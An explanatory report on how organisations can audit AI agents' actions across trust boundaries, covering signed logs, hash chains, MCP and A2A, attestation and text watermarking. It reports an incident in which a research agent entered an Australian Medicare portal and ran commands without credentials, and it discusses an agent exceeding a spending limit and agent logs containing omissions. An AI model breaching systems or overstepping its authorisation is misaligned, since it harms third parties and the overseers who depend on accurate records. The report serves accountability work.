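The Data Act lowers some switching costs much more than others. Vendors may charge only their direct costs for a switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that, although early termination penalties can remain. Providers of platforms and applications must offer open interfaces and export data in a machine-readable format, but the Data Act FAQ states that they do not have to help rebuild the service at the new vendor. The customer still has to translate its approval rules, adapt its prompts and test the agent again.

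Custom-built services are already exempt from some of these duties, including the ban on switching charges, and temporary test versions are exempt from all of them. The Commission has proposed wider exemptions in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Taylor Wessing explains that custom-made platforms and applications under contracts signed before 12 September 2025 would be exempt from the switching duties, apart from the rules on charges. Smaller providers would get the same exemption, which could matter for customers of agent start-ups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. The member states still have to agree a final text with the European Parliament, so the existing rules remain in force.

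## What goes missing when an agent acts across organisations

When an agent's action reaches another organisation, a company that has exported every record it can from its vendor still has only its own side of that action. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) gives the example of a company that authorises an agent to renew a cloud service. The agent sends a request to the cloud provider, which sees a valid request and its effect. The provider does not see what the employee asked for, what limits the company set, or whether some text the agent read changed the task. The company's log may cover all of this, but the company controls it.

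Suppose the employee approved one year of service for up to $5,000, the agent bought three years for $14,000, and the company wants its money back.

| Question | What the company can show | What the provider can show |
|---|---|---|
| What did the employee approve? | Its own log: one year, up to $5,000 | Nothing |
| Did other text change the task on the way? | Perhaps, if its harness saved the model's input | Nothing |
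| What did the agent request? | Its own log of the call | Its own log of the call |
| Did the request use the company's credentials? | Which agent held those credentials | Yes, from its own sign-in check |
| What changed on the account? | The confirmation it received | Its own service and billing records |
| Had the company withdrawn the agent's permission? | When it did so, by its own clock | When it learned of this, if it ever did |

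The company's log may be accurate, but the provider can't distinguish it from one that someone edited after seeing the bill. The provider would have the same difficulty if the two logs showed different requests, because its own log also belongs to an interested party. The logs are most useful where they overlap, but here both record only the request, which nobody disputes, while the spending limit appears only in the company's log.

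### Where a trust boundary lies

Li and Xia define a trust domain as one in which a single authority controls the keys, rules, main records and the services that report whether a permission is still valid, and can change any of them without asking anyone else. A trust boundary is where that control ends.

A boundary depends on who controls the evidence, so a network call alone does not create one. If the same IT department runs both an agent and the database it queries in another country, one authority controls all the evidence. Two subsidiaries in the same building can be separate domains if each runs its own systems. There may also be a boundary inside a deployment if the platform's vendor controls the run records and can change them on its own.

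Their test for whether outsiders need evidence they can check applies to a single claim, such as "the company authorised this renewal". It has three conditions, and all must hold:

- The claim depends on evidence or authority that more than one domain controls.
- At least one party must rely on the claim without letting whoever produced it control both the claim and the evidence.
- Someone must still be able to check or settle the claim after a permission has been withdrawn, a service has failed, records conflict or a dispute has begun.

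The renewal meets all three, but a company's decision about whether its agent followed an internal rule does not, because the company controls everything needed to decide it. Li and Xia treat an outside auditor who receives selected parts of a trace as a borderline case, since whether it meets all three depends on the purpose of the audit and what assurance the auditor will accept.

The second condition depends heavily on contracts. Cloud contracts commonly make customers responsible for whatever happens under their accounts. A provider with such a contract may not care what the employee approved, because it only has to show that the request used the company's credentials. The contract settles who pays, but the company's own auditor or insurer may still want to know what happened. The contract also does not bind an outsider whom the agent harmed. Li and Xia partly allow for this by tying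 each result to a named relying party, meaning whoever must accept, reject or dispute the action. Their work is conceptual, and they did not test it on real deployments or estimate how many agent actions would meet the three conditions.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The company could sign its log entries and send them to the provider. Li and Xia warn that a valid signature doesn't prove that an event happened or that the record is complete. The table separates six properties that readers of such a record could easily confuse.

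| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the named party issue this record? | The signature matches the company's key |
| Integrity | Has anyone changed it since? | The entry's hash matches a copy the provider saved that day |
| Completeness | Is anything missing? | The log omits a second request that the agent sent after the first timed out |
| Truth | Did the event happen? | A compromised harness signs an entry stating that the employee approved three years |
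| Authority | Was the agent allowed to do this? | The provider knows which agent called, but nothing shows that it could spend $14,000 |
| Legal effect | What follows from it? | An arbitrator holds the company to the contract although the agent exceeded its limit |

Li and Xia call what happens in the fourth row "evidence laundering". A compromised system signs a false statement, and the signature makes the statement look more reliable than it is. When much depends on the claim, they recommend support besides the producer's signature, such as the other party's record, an independent source, a working procedure for challenging the claim, or an assessor's report that states exactly what the assessor examined. They also propose a record format in which neither party can overwrite the other's statements. None of this helps if all the accepted sources collude.

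A complete and accurate log of the renewal would show that the agent exceeded its instructions, but not whether the company or the provider should bear the cost.

### How evidence gets lost on the way

Logs often identify only the last party in a delegation chain. Suppose the company's agent asks a reseller's agent to arrange the renewal, and the reseller's agent calls the provider with the reseller's key. The provider's log then names only the reseller. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the delegation standards in April. They found that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for delegated access on the web, handles one handoff well, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several. Each handoff is supposed to narrow the permission. The provider cannot check this because it sees the reseller's own permission, which may allow much more than the $5,000 the employee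 approved.

Providers often cannot identify even the agent that called them. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If twelve agents share one key, the provider can tell which company called but not which agent.

An auditor may also struggle to match the two organisations' records because they use different identifiers. The company's trace numbers each run and step, while the provider's log numbers each request. If the harness saved the provider's number from the reply, the auditor can match the entries exactly. Otherwise the auditor has to match them by account, time and content, which fails if the company's agents sent thirty identical renewals in the same minute. Tracing standards let a request carry a shared identifier, but companies often remove or replace identifiers that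 arrive from outside, for security and privacy reasons.

Clocks can also make the order of events impossible to establish. Suppose the company's clock may be wrong by up to *a* seconds and the provider's by up to *b*. If the two logs place events *d* seconds apart, an auditor can be sure of the order only when

d > a + b

Suppose the company logged the withdrawal of the agent's permission at 15:40:00 and the provider logged the renewal at 15:40:02. If one clock can be off by 3 seconds and the other by 1, the renewal could have come first. Li and Xia recommend recording causal links as well as times, for example by having each decision refer to the request that prompted it, because a decision cannot come before its request. The auditor also needs to know whether the permission was valid when the renewal happened. A check a month later would show only that the permission was invalid by then.

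Context often disappears when someone forwards an agent's output. For example, a provider's reply to a renewal request may include a contract number, a request number and the exact terms. If the agent tells the company's accountants only "renewal confirmed", they get none of these details and cannot trace the statement back to the run that produced it.

Privacy duties limit what the company and the provider can show each other, as they limit what a company can show a complainant, so each may release only an edited extract. Li and Xia recommend that an extract list what the discloser removed and under whose authority, so the recipient can challenge the omissions. A cryptographic proof could show that the extract matches the stored original, but not that the original was complete. A hash can't replace a withheld document either, because nobody can read the terms of a renewal from it.

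### What MCP and A2A carry

Two open protocols carry much of the traffic between agents and outside systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent's harness to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent give a task to another.

An MCP tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments and an ID that links the reply to the call. The reply contains the result and can mark it as an error. MCP has no standard field for an employee's instruction, a spending limit or an approval. Its specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but this happens on the agent's side, and the tool's operator receives no record of it. Developers can attach extra data to a message, so a company could include an approval, but other companies' software would have no agreed way to interpret it.

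MCP can use OAuth tokens to control access to remote tools. A server that receives a token must not pass it on to another service and has to use separate credentials there. This prevents the token from being used where its issuer never intended, but the service at the end of the chain may receive only the server's credentials. Otsuka and colleagues describe identity as outside MCP's scope by design.

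They wrote before MCP's July 2026 release, which added support for central control of access. According to Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, a company can now use its existing identity provider to decide which agents may reach which systems. This could give an auditor good evidence of what access the company granted, but not of what an agent did with it. Duraphe writes that MCP still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. The 2025 versions did let a server send log messages to the harness, but these were meant for diagnosis, and the server's developer chose what went into them.

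With A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its operator, address, skills and sign-in requirements. Another agent sends it a message. For longer work, the sender receives a task identifier, status updates and the finished output. The operator can sign the card so others can detect changes. Otsuka and colleagues point out that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols.

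A2A's designers built it to keep each agent's internal workings hidden from other agents. If the reseller's agent arranged the renewal through A2A, the company would receive a status of "completed" and perhaps a contract. It would not normally receive the agent's plan, the tools it used or the names of any other agents it hired. This design lets agents built on different software work together, and lets competitors' agents do so without revealing trade secrets. But a dishonest or compromised reseller could use an undeclared tool, or invent a result, and return output that looks normal.

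A step that A2A hides from the company may still be in the reseller's log. The protocol doesn't stop a reseller from keeping a full trace or sharing it under a contract.

### Agents that websites cannot recognise

Many agents use ordinary websites without any agent protocol. If an agent works through an employee's signed-in browser, the website's log shows the employee's account and an ordinary browser. Most products in the AI Agent Index were not documented as telling outsiders by default that they were AI.

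The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that agents have identities separate from their users and carry proof of whom they act for and what they may do. They note that systems increasingly create agents for a single task and delete them soon afterwards, so long-lasting credentials do not suit such agents. Chinese regulators have proposed a central register where people could look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities.

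Signed web requests are a partial remedy. The agent's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key, which the agent's software uses to sign parts of each request, such as the website's address and the time. The website then checks the signature against the public key. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its outgoing requests this way, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, uses parts of the same standard to verify agents.

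A valid signature shows which operator's key signed the request, but not who gave the task or whether the operator permitted the action. It also protects only the parts of the request that the software signed. If the software signed only the address and time, the website could not use the signature to detect a change to the order itself. Signing is also voluntary, so a website cannot tell whether an unsigned request came from a person, an ordinary program or an agent whose operator chose not to sign.

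### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website. This was not a customer's deployment, but much like the cloud provider, the government could examine its own systems and had no record of the agent's task.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, the date in the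 United States at the time.

OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next day in a daily check of the inbox. They began testing its claims on 14 September and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. On 24 September, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the Prime Minister's public account, including the statement that there was no evidence of access to personal information.

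Within five days of the email, the agency could confirm for itself that the weakness was real, but it depended on OpenAI for most other details. According to the email, the model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of its internal files and settings, and created a small test file. The agency could check its own server for traces of those actions if it had kept the right logs. But no server log would show what task the agent had, or whether anyone at OpenAI had told it to get past the portal's restrictions.

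OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence" in its first email. The agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian. If that is right, part of the delay in getting the evidence came from the government.

Outsiders had even less evidence. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Journalists at Recorded Future News had instead examined archived copies of the portal's public code, which they found directed visitors to a page that required no login. They suggested that the agent might not have needed to hack anything. OpenAI's email, made public a few days later, describes considerably more than reading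 an open page. The archived code was good evidence of how the portal handled ordinary visitors, but it could not show which requests this agent had sent.

Public records from elsewhere helped a little. Martin also describes how Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used a public website-scanning service to find similar activity against several other sites in May and June. Transluce linked this activity to agents that researchers had previously attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI responded that much of it overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

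The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were both inadequate. It also concluded that AI developers have the best view of how their models behave, and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in November that the government had backed all 18 recommendations.

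### Piecing together the Drift breach

One company held most of the missing evidence in the Medicare case, but it was split among several companies in a 2025 attack on Drift, an AI chat product from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts. Attackers stole the access tokens for those connections and used them in August to copy data from hundreds of organisations.

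Salesforce's systems received valid tokens from an integration that the customers had approved. Each customer had to search its own Salesforce logs to learn what the attackers had taken. The attackers had deleted some of their query jobs, but Google's threat researchers reported that the logs were unaffected. Those logs could not show how the attackers got the tokens, so investigators needed evidence from Salesloft. There they traced the intrusion to the company's code repository account and then to Drift's cloud environment. Google separately found that the attackers had used stolen tokens to open a small number of its customers' email accounts.

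The attackers used Drift's credentials directly, so the chat agent did not take these actions. Investigators could not have learned this from a log that contained only the integration's name. To separate the attackers' activity from Drift's normal work, they relied on details such as network addresses and the software that made the requests.

### Who keeps the trail together

Bengio and colleagues address this problem in one sentence of their guidance. They write that when several agents work together, keeping the audit trail coherent across organisations "falls to whoever operates the orchestration layer", which is the software that divides a task among agents and collects their results.

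This works well if one company runs that software. In the original cloud renewal, the company's harness directs every step until the request reaches the provider, so the company can assign an identifier, send it with the request and save the provider's reply. The company still cannot make the provider keep its own records or hand them over.

The rule is much less clear for a longer chain. If the company's agent delegates work to the reseller's agent, and that agent delegates work to a third company's agent, each company orchestrates only the part it started. Because A2A lets agents keep their internals private, the first company may not know that the third exists.

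One option is to make the company that started the task responsible for the whole audit trail. It knows the original instruction, but it has no authority over records further down the chain. Another is to make each company responsible for its own handoff. Each would pass on an identifier and the limits it received, and keep a receipt. Each company has less to do under this arrangement, but one careless participant can break the trail. If each handoff has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, independently of the others, a chain of five has only a 59% chance of being complete (0.9⁵). A shared platform could do better by recording every handoff in one place, but the participants would have to trust its operator.

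Li and Xia propose that the participants settle this before the agent acts, by agreeing on whose signatures to accept, where to check whether a permission is still valid, who coordinates after an incident and who decides disputes. This suits companies that regularly do business with each other. It would not have helped Services Australia, which had no agreement with OpenAI about the agent and did not know it was dealing with an agent. Under the Singapore rule, responsibility for the trail would presumably have fallen to OpenAI, whose agent had broken in.

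## Records that another organisation can check

The cloud provider in the renewal dispute has little reason to trust the company's log, and the company has good reasons not to publish its harness. They can still exchange evidence, because checking a hash or a signature requires only the record, a public formula and sometimes a public key. The provider can therefore check a log for alterations without seeing the software that wrote it. How much this check proves depends on who keeps the record and who else saw the event.

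### A hash chain worked by hand

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are too long to work out on paper, but a toy version behaves in much the same way. It multiplies the previous entry's hash by 7, adds the dollar amount in the current log entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

| Log entry | Amount | Sum | Hash |
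|---|---|---|---|
| Employee approves a renewal up to this limit | 5,000 | 7 × 0 + 5,000 = 5,000 | 53 |
| Agent requests three years of service | 14,000 | 7 × 53 + 14,000 = 14,371 | 15 |
| Provider confirms the purchase | 14,000 | 7 × 15 + 14,000 = 14,105 | 40 |

Suppose an administrator changes the limit to $15,000 to hide the overspending. The hash of the approval should now be 62, but the log still has 53, so anyone who repeats the sum will find the edit. If the administrator also replaces 53 with 62, the agent's request fails the check, because its hash should now be 78 instead of 15.

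The toy hash function has only 97 possible outputs, so a limit of $5,097 would pass unnoticed. SHA-256 has so many possible outputs that an accidental match is practically impossible, and its designers meant it to prevent deliberate matches too.

The administrator can still hide the edit by recalculating every hash. The new chain of 62, 78 and 93 is as consistent as the old one. Digital signatures would stop someone who lacks the signing key, but the company holds its own key and can sign the new version. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the remaining chain of 53 and 15 is still valid. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a signed chain of agent actions. The check caught every kind of edit they tried but missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

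A chain also doesn't reveal an event that the harness never logged. If the agent sent an extra request without an entry, all three hashes would still be correct. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a harness's log of its own activity. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

### Outside timestamps

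A company can prevent later rewriting by giving an outside witness the log's entry count and latest hash at regular intervals. If a witness had stored "three entries, 40", both the rewritten chain ending in 93 and the shortened chain would fail the check.

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that writes such chains for agents. Anyone can check a chain without a key or an account. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the work by selling a witness service, and said in August that most adopters were engineers and security researchers trying it out.

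The witness has to be independent. A company acting as its own witness could change both the log and the stored numbers, so its records would prove nothing to a customer. If the witness collects the numbers every hour, the company has up to an hour to rewrite recent entries. The witness receives only a count and a hash, so it cannot tell whether an event is missing.

### Reconciling two logs of five actions

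Finding an event that is missing from a company's log requires a record from someone else who saw it. For example, if the company's agent sends a provider five requests and the company's harness logs only successful ones, finding any failed requests would require the provider's records.

| Request | Company's log | Provider's log |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the current plan | Completed | Completed |
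| 2. List terms and prices | Completed | Completed |
| 3. Check the payment method | Completed | Completed |
| 4. Renew for one year at $4,800 | No entry | Refused, term no longer offered |
| 5. Renew for three years at $14,000 | Completed | Completed |

The company's four entries form a valid chain, but an auditor who matches the logs by request number finds that request 4 appears only in the provider's log. The agent first tried to make the purchase the employee had approved, and exceeded the limit only after the provider refused. An auditor with only the company's log might conclude that the agent had ignored the limit from the start.

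The mismatch does not establish which log is right. The harness may have missed the request, someone at the company may have deleted it, or the provider may have invented it. An outside timestamp can help distinguish between these explanations. If a witness stored a count of four entries and the matching hash that afternoon, the company did not delete the fifth entry after the dispute began.

If the company signed each request, the provider could produce the signed copy of request 4 as evidence that it had not invented the request. The provider could not have forged the signature without the company's key.

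The company also needs protection, because the provider might not want to disclose that it had withdrawn the one-year term. If the provider signs a receipt for every request, including those it refuses, the company can prove the refusal even if the provider's log omits it. But a harness that loses log entries can also lose receipts. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The owner can look up the receipts for an access token without relying on the agent, and in this case would find five.

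Sello does not force a service to issue receipts. The paper acknowledges that a service could suppress them or collude with the agent's operator, and that services may have little incentive to adopt the protocol. It reports timings for the cryptographic operations but no trial between real organisations.

Reconciliation also works only for events that both organisations could see. The provider's log can't be used to confirm the employee's approval, and if neither organisation had logged request 4, comparing the logs would not have revealed it.

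### The delay from signing records

Signing every tool call adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested their own recorder, which saved each call in a signed hash chain, and measured a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls. The overhead was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. At the median overhead, an agent that made 20 tool calls would take about 0.17 seconds longer, while a single model response typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

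The 8.3 milliseconds cover the whole recording path, including communication between programs, so signing accounts for only part of them. Nguyen and Husain needed about 0.024 milliseconds to add a signed entry to a chain within a single program on a laptop. Neither figure covers storing the records for years, and independent researchers have not yet repeated Nian and colleagues' measurement. Even so, a company would struggle to argue that signed records make its agent too slow.

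### One request through Agent Trust Infrastructure

Agent Trust Infrastructure, which Nguyen and Husain published in November 2026, lets one organisation check another's agent before acting on its request. Each organisation runs a certificate authority, which issues signed certificates that tie an agent's key to the organisation. Two organisations start by exchanging their authorities' public keys. A request from the company to the provider would then go through these steps:

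1. The company's agent signs the request and attaches its certificate.
2. The provider's checking software confirms that the signature matches the agent's key.
3. The software checks that the company's authority issued the certificate, that the certificate is for one of the company's own agents, and that it has not expired. It also checks that the provider has not revoked its trust in the company.
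4. The software confirms that the provider's own agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions.
5. When the provider's agent tries to use a tool, the software applies the provider's rules. In the tested version, another organisation may read the provider's records but not change them.
6. The provider adds each allowed action to its own signed chain, with the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the arguments.

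The provider can also require a signed report of what the calling agent is running and compare it with the configuration the company's authority approved. This lets the provider check the agent's setup without reading its code. But the report comes from the company's own machine, so an attacker who controls that machine can falsify it.

The rule in step 5 would block the renewal, because a renewal changes the provider's records. A real provider would need a rule that allowed purchases. Even then, the log would not contain the employee's $5,000 limit, because the current version does not record who delegated what to whom. The log also records allowed actions, so a request that failed a check might leave no entry.

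Nguyen and Husain tested the design in a simulation of eight organisations. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84% across 14 kinds of attack. This is good evidence that the checks block many attacks, but little evidence about auditing across organisations, because the whole simulation ran as a single program and all the organisations wrote to one shared log. When a request passed from one organisation to another, the only entry check was whether the receiving side had revoked its trust in the sender. The researchers have released the software as an open-source package, but their results come from the simulation.

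### The evidence envelope and the IETF draft

Li and Xia propose a record that would include the spending limit. Their "evidence envelope" starts with a manifest that identifies the action, the organisations involved, and who will rely on the evidence and for what purpose. Each organisation then adds its own signed statements, which refer to that manifest. Anyone who wants to correct a statement has to add a new one.

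For the renewal, the company would state that the employee had authorised one year of service for up to $5,000. The provider would add its decision to accept the request, the policy behind it, and a statement that it had sold three years for $14,000. If the company disputed the sale, it would add a challenge giving the statement it contested, its grounds and the remedy it wanted. Further statements could record when the company withdrew the agent's permission, or what someone had removed from an edited copy.

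The envelope would be most useful if the provider received the company's statement before the sale. The provider could then see that $14,000 was over the limit and refuse. If it went ahead anyway, it could hardly claim later that it had not known about the limit. The provider would still rely on the company's word about what the employee had approved.

In May 2026, two engineers submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), proposes that the user's system, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records. Every request would carry a shared "audit context" containing an identifier for the whole run, a reference to the preceding event and the chain of parties on whose behalf the agent is acting. An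 auditor could use this information to join the separate logs.

The draft describes four kinds of record, which cover conversations and approvals, actions, delegations, and changes in permission. An auditor could work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment by going through the permission changes in order. The service would record each request as it arrived, instead of relying on the agent's account of it. The participants could also register their records in a transparency log, an append-only public record that makes it hard to show different histories to different people. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not deal with a service that refuses to keep records, or with collusion among all the parties.

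| Design | What the two organisations must adopt | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Trust Infrastructure | Each other's public keys, signed requests and checking software | A released package, and tests in a single-program simulation |
| Evidence envelope | A common record format, a list of accepted signers, and rules for missing evidence, disclosure and disputes | A written design, with no prototype |
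| IETF draft | Shared identifiers in every request and compatible records on both sides | A written design with sample records; its field names are placeholders |
| Sello receipts | Receipts that the service signs and publishes, and an encryption key from the agent's owner | Timing tests of the cryptographic operations |

The envelope would give an auditor the most information about the renewal, but the two organisations would have to agree on much more beforehand. A cloud provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to negotiate those terms with each of them, which is a good argument for a common standard. The IETF draft is still far from being one. It is an early proposal with no official standing and was due to expire on 19 November 2026 unless its authors replaced it.

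### Hardware attestation for agents in a cloud

Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust reports from a machine's owner. Some processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory, so the cloud company that runs the hardware cannot read it. The processor also calculates a hash of the software that starts in the virtual machine and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies.

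*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype called Omega that extends this method to agents. The processor measures a small monitoring program before the program starts. That program then checks the firmware and the operating system as they load. The graphics processor that runs the model provides its own signed report. Omega also measures the agent's code, the model and the policy that limits the agent's actions. After each task, it adds hashes of the input and the result. The user supplies a fresh random number for the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

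The report links a result to a specific input, program and model. If the disputed email had come from such a system, an auditor could determine which version of the model wrote it. A customer usually has to trust what the vendor says about this.

The auditor also needs to know what the hashes should be. With open-source software, the auditor can in principle build the program and calculate its hash. With private software, an assessor could inspect the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the hash of the approved version. Outsiders could then confirm that a deployment ran the approved version without reading the code themselves.

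Auditors would still rely on the assessor's judgement of the code, because attestation identifies a program but does not show that it works properly. A harness with no field for approvals would pass every check, but the auditor could not apply the approval rule. Attestation also can't prove that an outside database returned accurate data.

Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of that work, but hashing the input and result takes about 0.2 seconds each time. In tests on web-based tasks, excluding measurement time, each step took 7% longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter way of packaging software.

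Users of Omega have to trust AMD and Nvidia, which make the chips, and the developers of Omega's own software. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks and "side-channel" attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. They verified the attestation protocol with an automated proof tool, assuming that the hardware reports are sound. The prototype lacks the design's hardware barriers between agents and the rest of the system, and the performance tests ran without the start-up checks.

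The method works only if the model runs on hardware that can produce these reports. A company that calls a closed model over the internet could attest its own harness, but the vendor would have to provide evidence about the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For example, a company might prove that a logged purchase was below its spending limit without disclosing either figure.

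Using such proofs for agents is mostly a proposal so far. Li (2025), in *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native*, suggests using them to disclose selected parts of an agent's log, but calls the paper a "vision proposal" and reports no tests. Nguyen and Husain describe another system, BAID, that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show which program an agent is running. That would provide some of the same evidence as hardware attestation, but it falls far short of proving that a large model wrote a particular email.

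These proofs also depend on the accuracy of the records behind them. If the harness logged a $14,000 purchase as $4,000, the company could still produce a valid proof that the logged amount was below $5,000.

Li also mentions Merkle proofs, which use ordinary hashes and are much simpler. The company hashes its entries in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. It can later disclose one entry and a few of the intermediate hashes (about ten for a log of 1,000 entries), and the provider can confirm that the entry belongs to the log without seeing the other entries.

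### Identifying an agent from its text

Sometimes the auditor has no log. Someone may have copied an agent's draft into an email, or a reseller may have forwarded a report by several agents without any record of which agent wrote which part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested what they call implicit execution tracing, a way to recover some of that information.

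A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) according to a set of probabilities. The method slightly shifts those probabilities in a pattern set by the agent's secret key. An auditor who holds all the keys can score the text against each agent's pattern. The software averages the scores over 64 tokens at a time, looks for points where the best match changes, and assigns each stretch of text to an agent.

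In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted for the comparison, assigned about 74% to 84% correctly. The best method without a hidden signal, a statistical model that compared the text with a prototype for each agent, assigned 73% to 77% correctly. The new method's accuracy was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than that model's, depending on the number of agents and how they worked together. Two commercial language models assigned fewer than a third of the tokens correctly.

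The researchers also tested a harder task, in which a model read the transcript of a failed job and named the agent responsible. With all the names in place, the model was right 33% to 54% of the time, depending on the procedure. After the researchers removed all identity data, accuracy fell to between 0% and 4% without the hidden signal, and to about 21% to 24% with it. This comparison somewhat favours the signal, because a transcript with neither names nor the signal gives the model almost no way to identify anyone. Even with the signal, more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which is far too many for an auditor to assign blame.

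The agents have to add the signal as they write, and someone has to keep a register of their keys. A company that uses a closed model usually can't change the model's token probabilities in this way, so the vendor would have to add the signal. The researchers did not test deliberate forgery or removal. Ordinary editing weakens the signal, and translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. A one-line email would probably be too short to analyse.

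Even perfect results would show only which agent wrote a sentence, not whether that agent sent the email, whether anyone approved it, or whether someone had altered the surviving records.

### Full records and data minimisation

More complete records help auditors but can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, lists this conflict among its limitations. It suggests selective recording, redaction and restricted access, but does not show which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

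Records shared between organisations can also reveal information through their structure. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared identifier could let services link a person's activities, while a delegation chain discloses who else took part. Even an entry containing only a hash shows that an interaction took place and when. They propose using different identifiers for different services and replacing the delegation chain with an opaque code when a request leaves the company. Only the company could then reconstruct the chain, so an auditor would again depend on the company's records.

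| Compromise | What the auditor may lose |
|---|---|
| Log a hash and keep the text elsewhere | The content, if nobody keeps a copy |
| Delete the text sooner than the rest of the entry | The ability to apply rules that depend on the wording |
| Remove personal details before storage | Evidence of whether the text identified someone |
| Use a different identifier for each service | An easy way to match logs from different organisations |
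| Encrypt the entry for a named auditor | Checks by anyone else |

Hashing may not be enough to protect privacy. If the log contains only the hash of a customer number, someone can calculate the hash of every possible number and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the number before hashing it. If it later deletes both the original text and the random value, the chain remains valid but the hash is almost useless for identifying the customer. Until then, the company can link the hash to a person, so data protection law may treat it as personal data.

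Redaction has a similar weakness. Halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of a tool call's full arguments. Its redaction looks for common formats of passwords and personal data, as Zorz explains, so it could miss a sentence that identifies a customer by describing them.

The company would not need to keep the text of the disputed email, because the recipient already has a copy. It could instead log a hash of the exact message and save the random value. An auditor could then hash the recipient's copy and confirm that the agent's log refers to the same text. This would work only if the recipient had kept the message exactly as it arrived, because even an extra space would produce a different hash.

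## Access through contracts, law and outside assessors

An auditor needs access to the company's log to match a hash to the recipient's copy of the email. A contract or a law can require the company to give that access, and a few companies have voluntarily invited outsiders in. How much the auditor can establish then depends on how much they can see inside the company.

### Four levels of access

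The table compares four levels of access on the five conditions for an audit: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

| Access | Conditions the auditor can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the product only | None directly | Whether the agent logged anything |
| Documents and logs | Policy checkability, because the auditor can see which fields exist; the other four in part | Events missing from the supplied records, and who could have rewritten them |
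| Staff and internal systems | All five, for evidence that the company controls | Records that vendors and other organisations hold |
| Model internals | None of the five | What the agent did and who approved it |

An auditor learns more from using the product when they can check the results against the company's logs. They could send a customer-service agent 20 test requests, note the time and text of each, and later ask the company for the matching entries. If the company can produce only 18, its log does not cover every request.

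Model internals are a model's weights and the numbers it computes as it runs. They matter a great deal to researchers who study whether a model might deceive its developers, and they might help explain why a model included a confidential sentence. For the disputed email, though, an assessor would probably learn more from an hour with the mail gateway's administrator.

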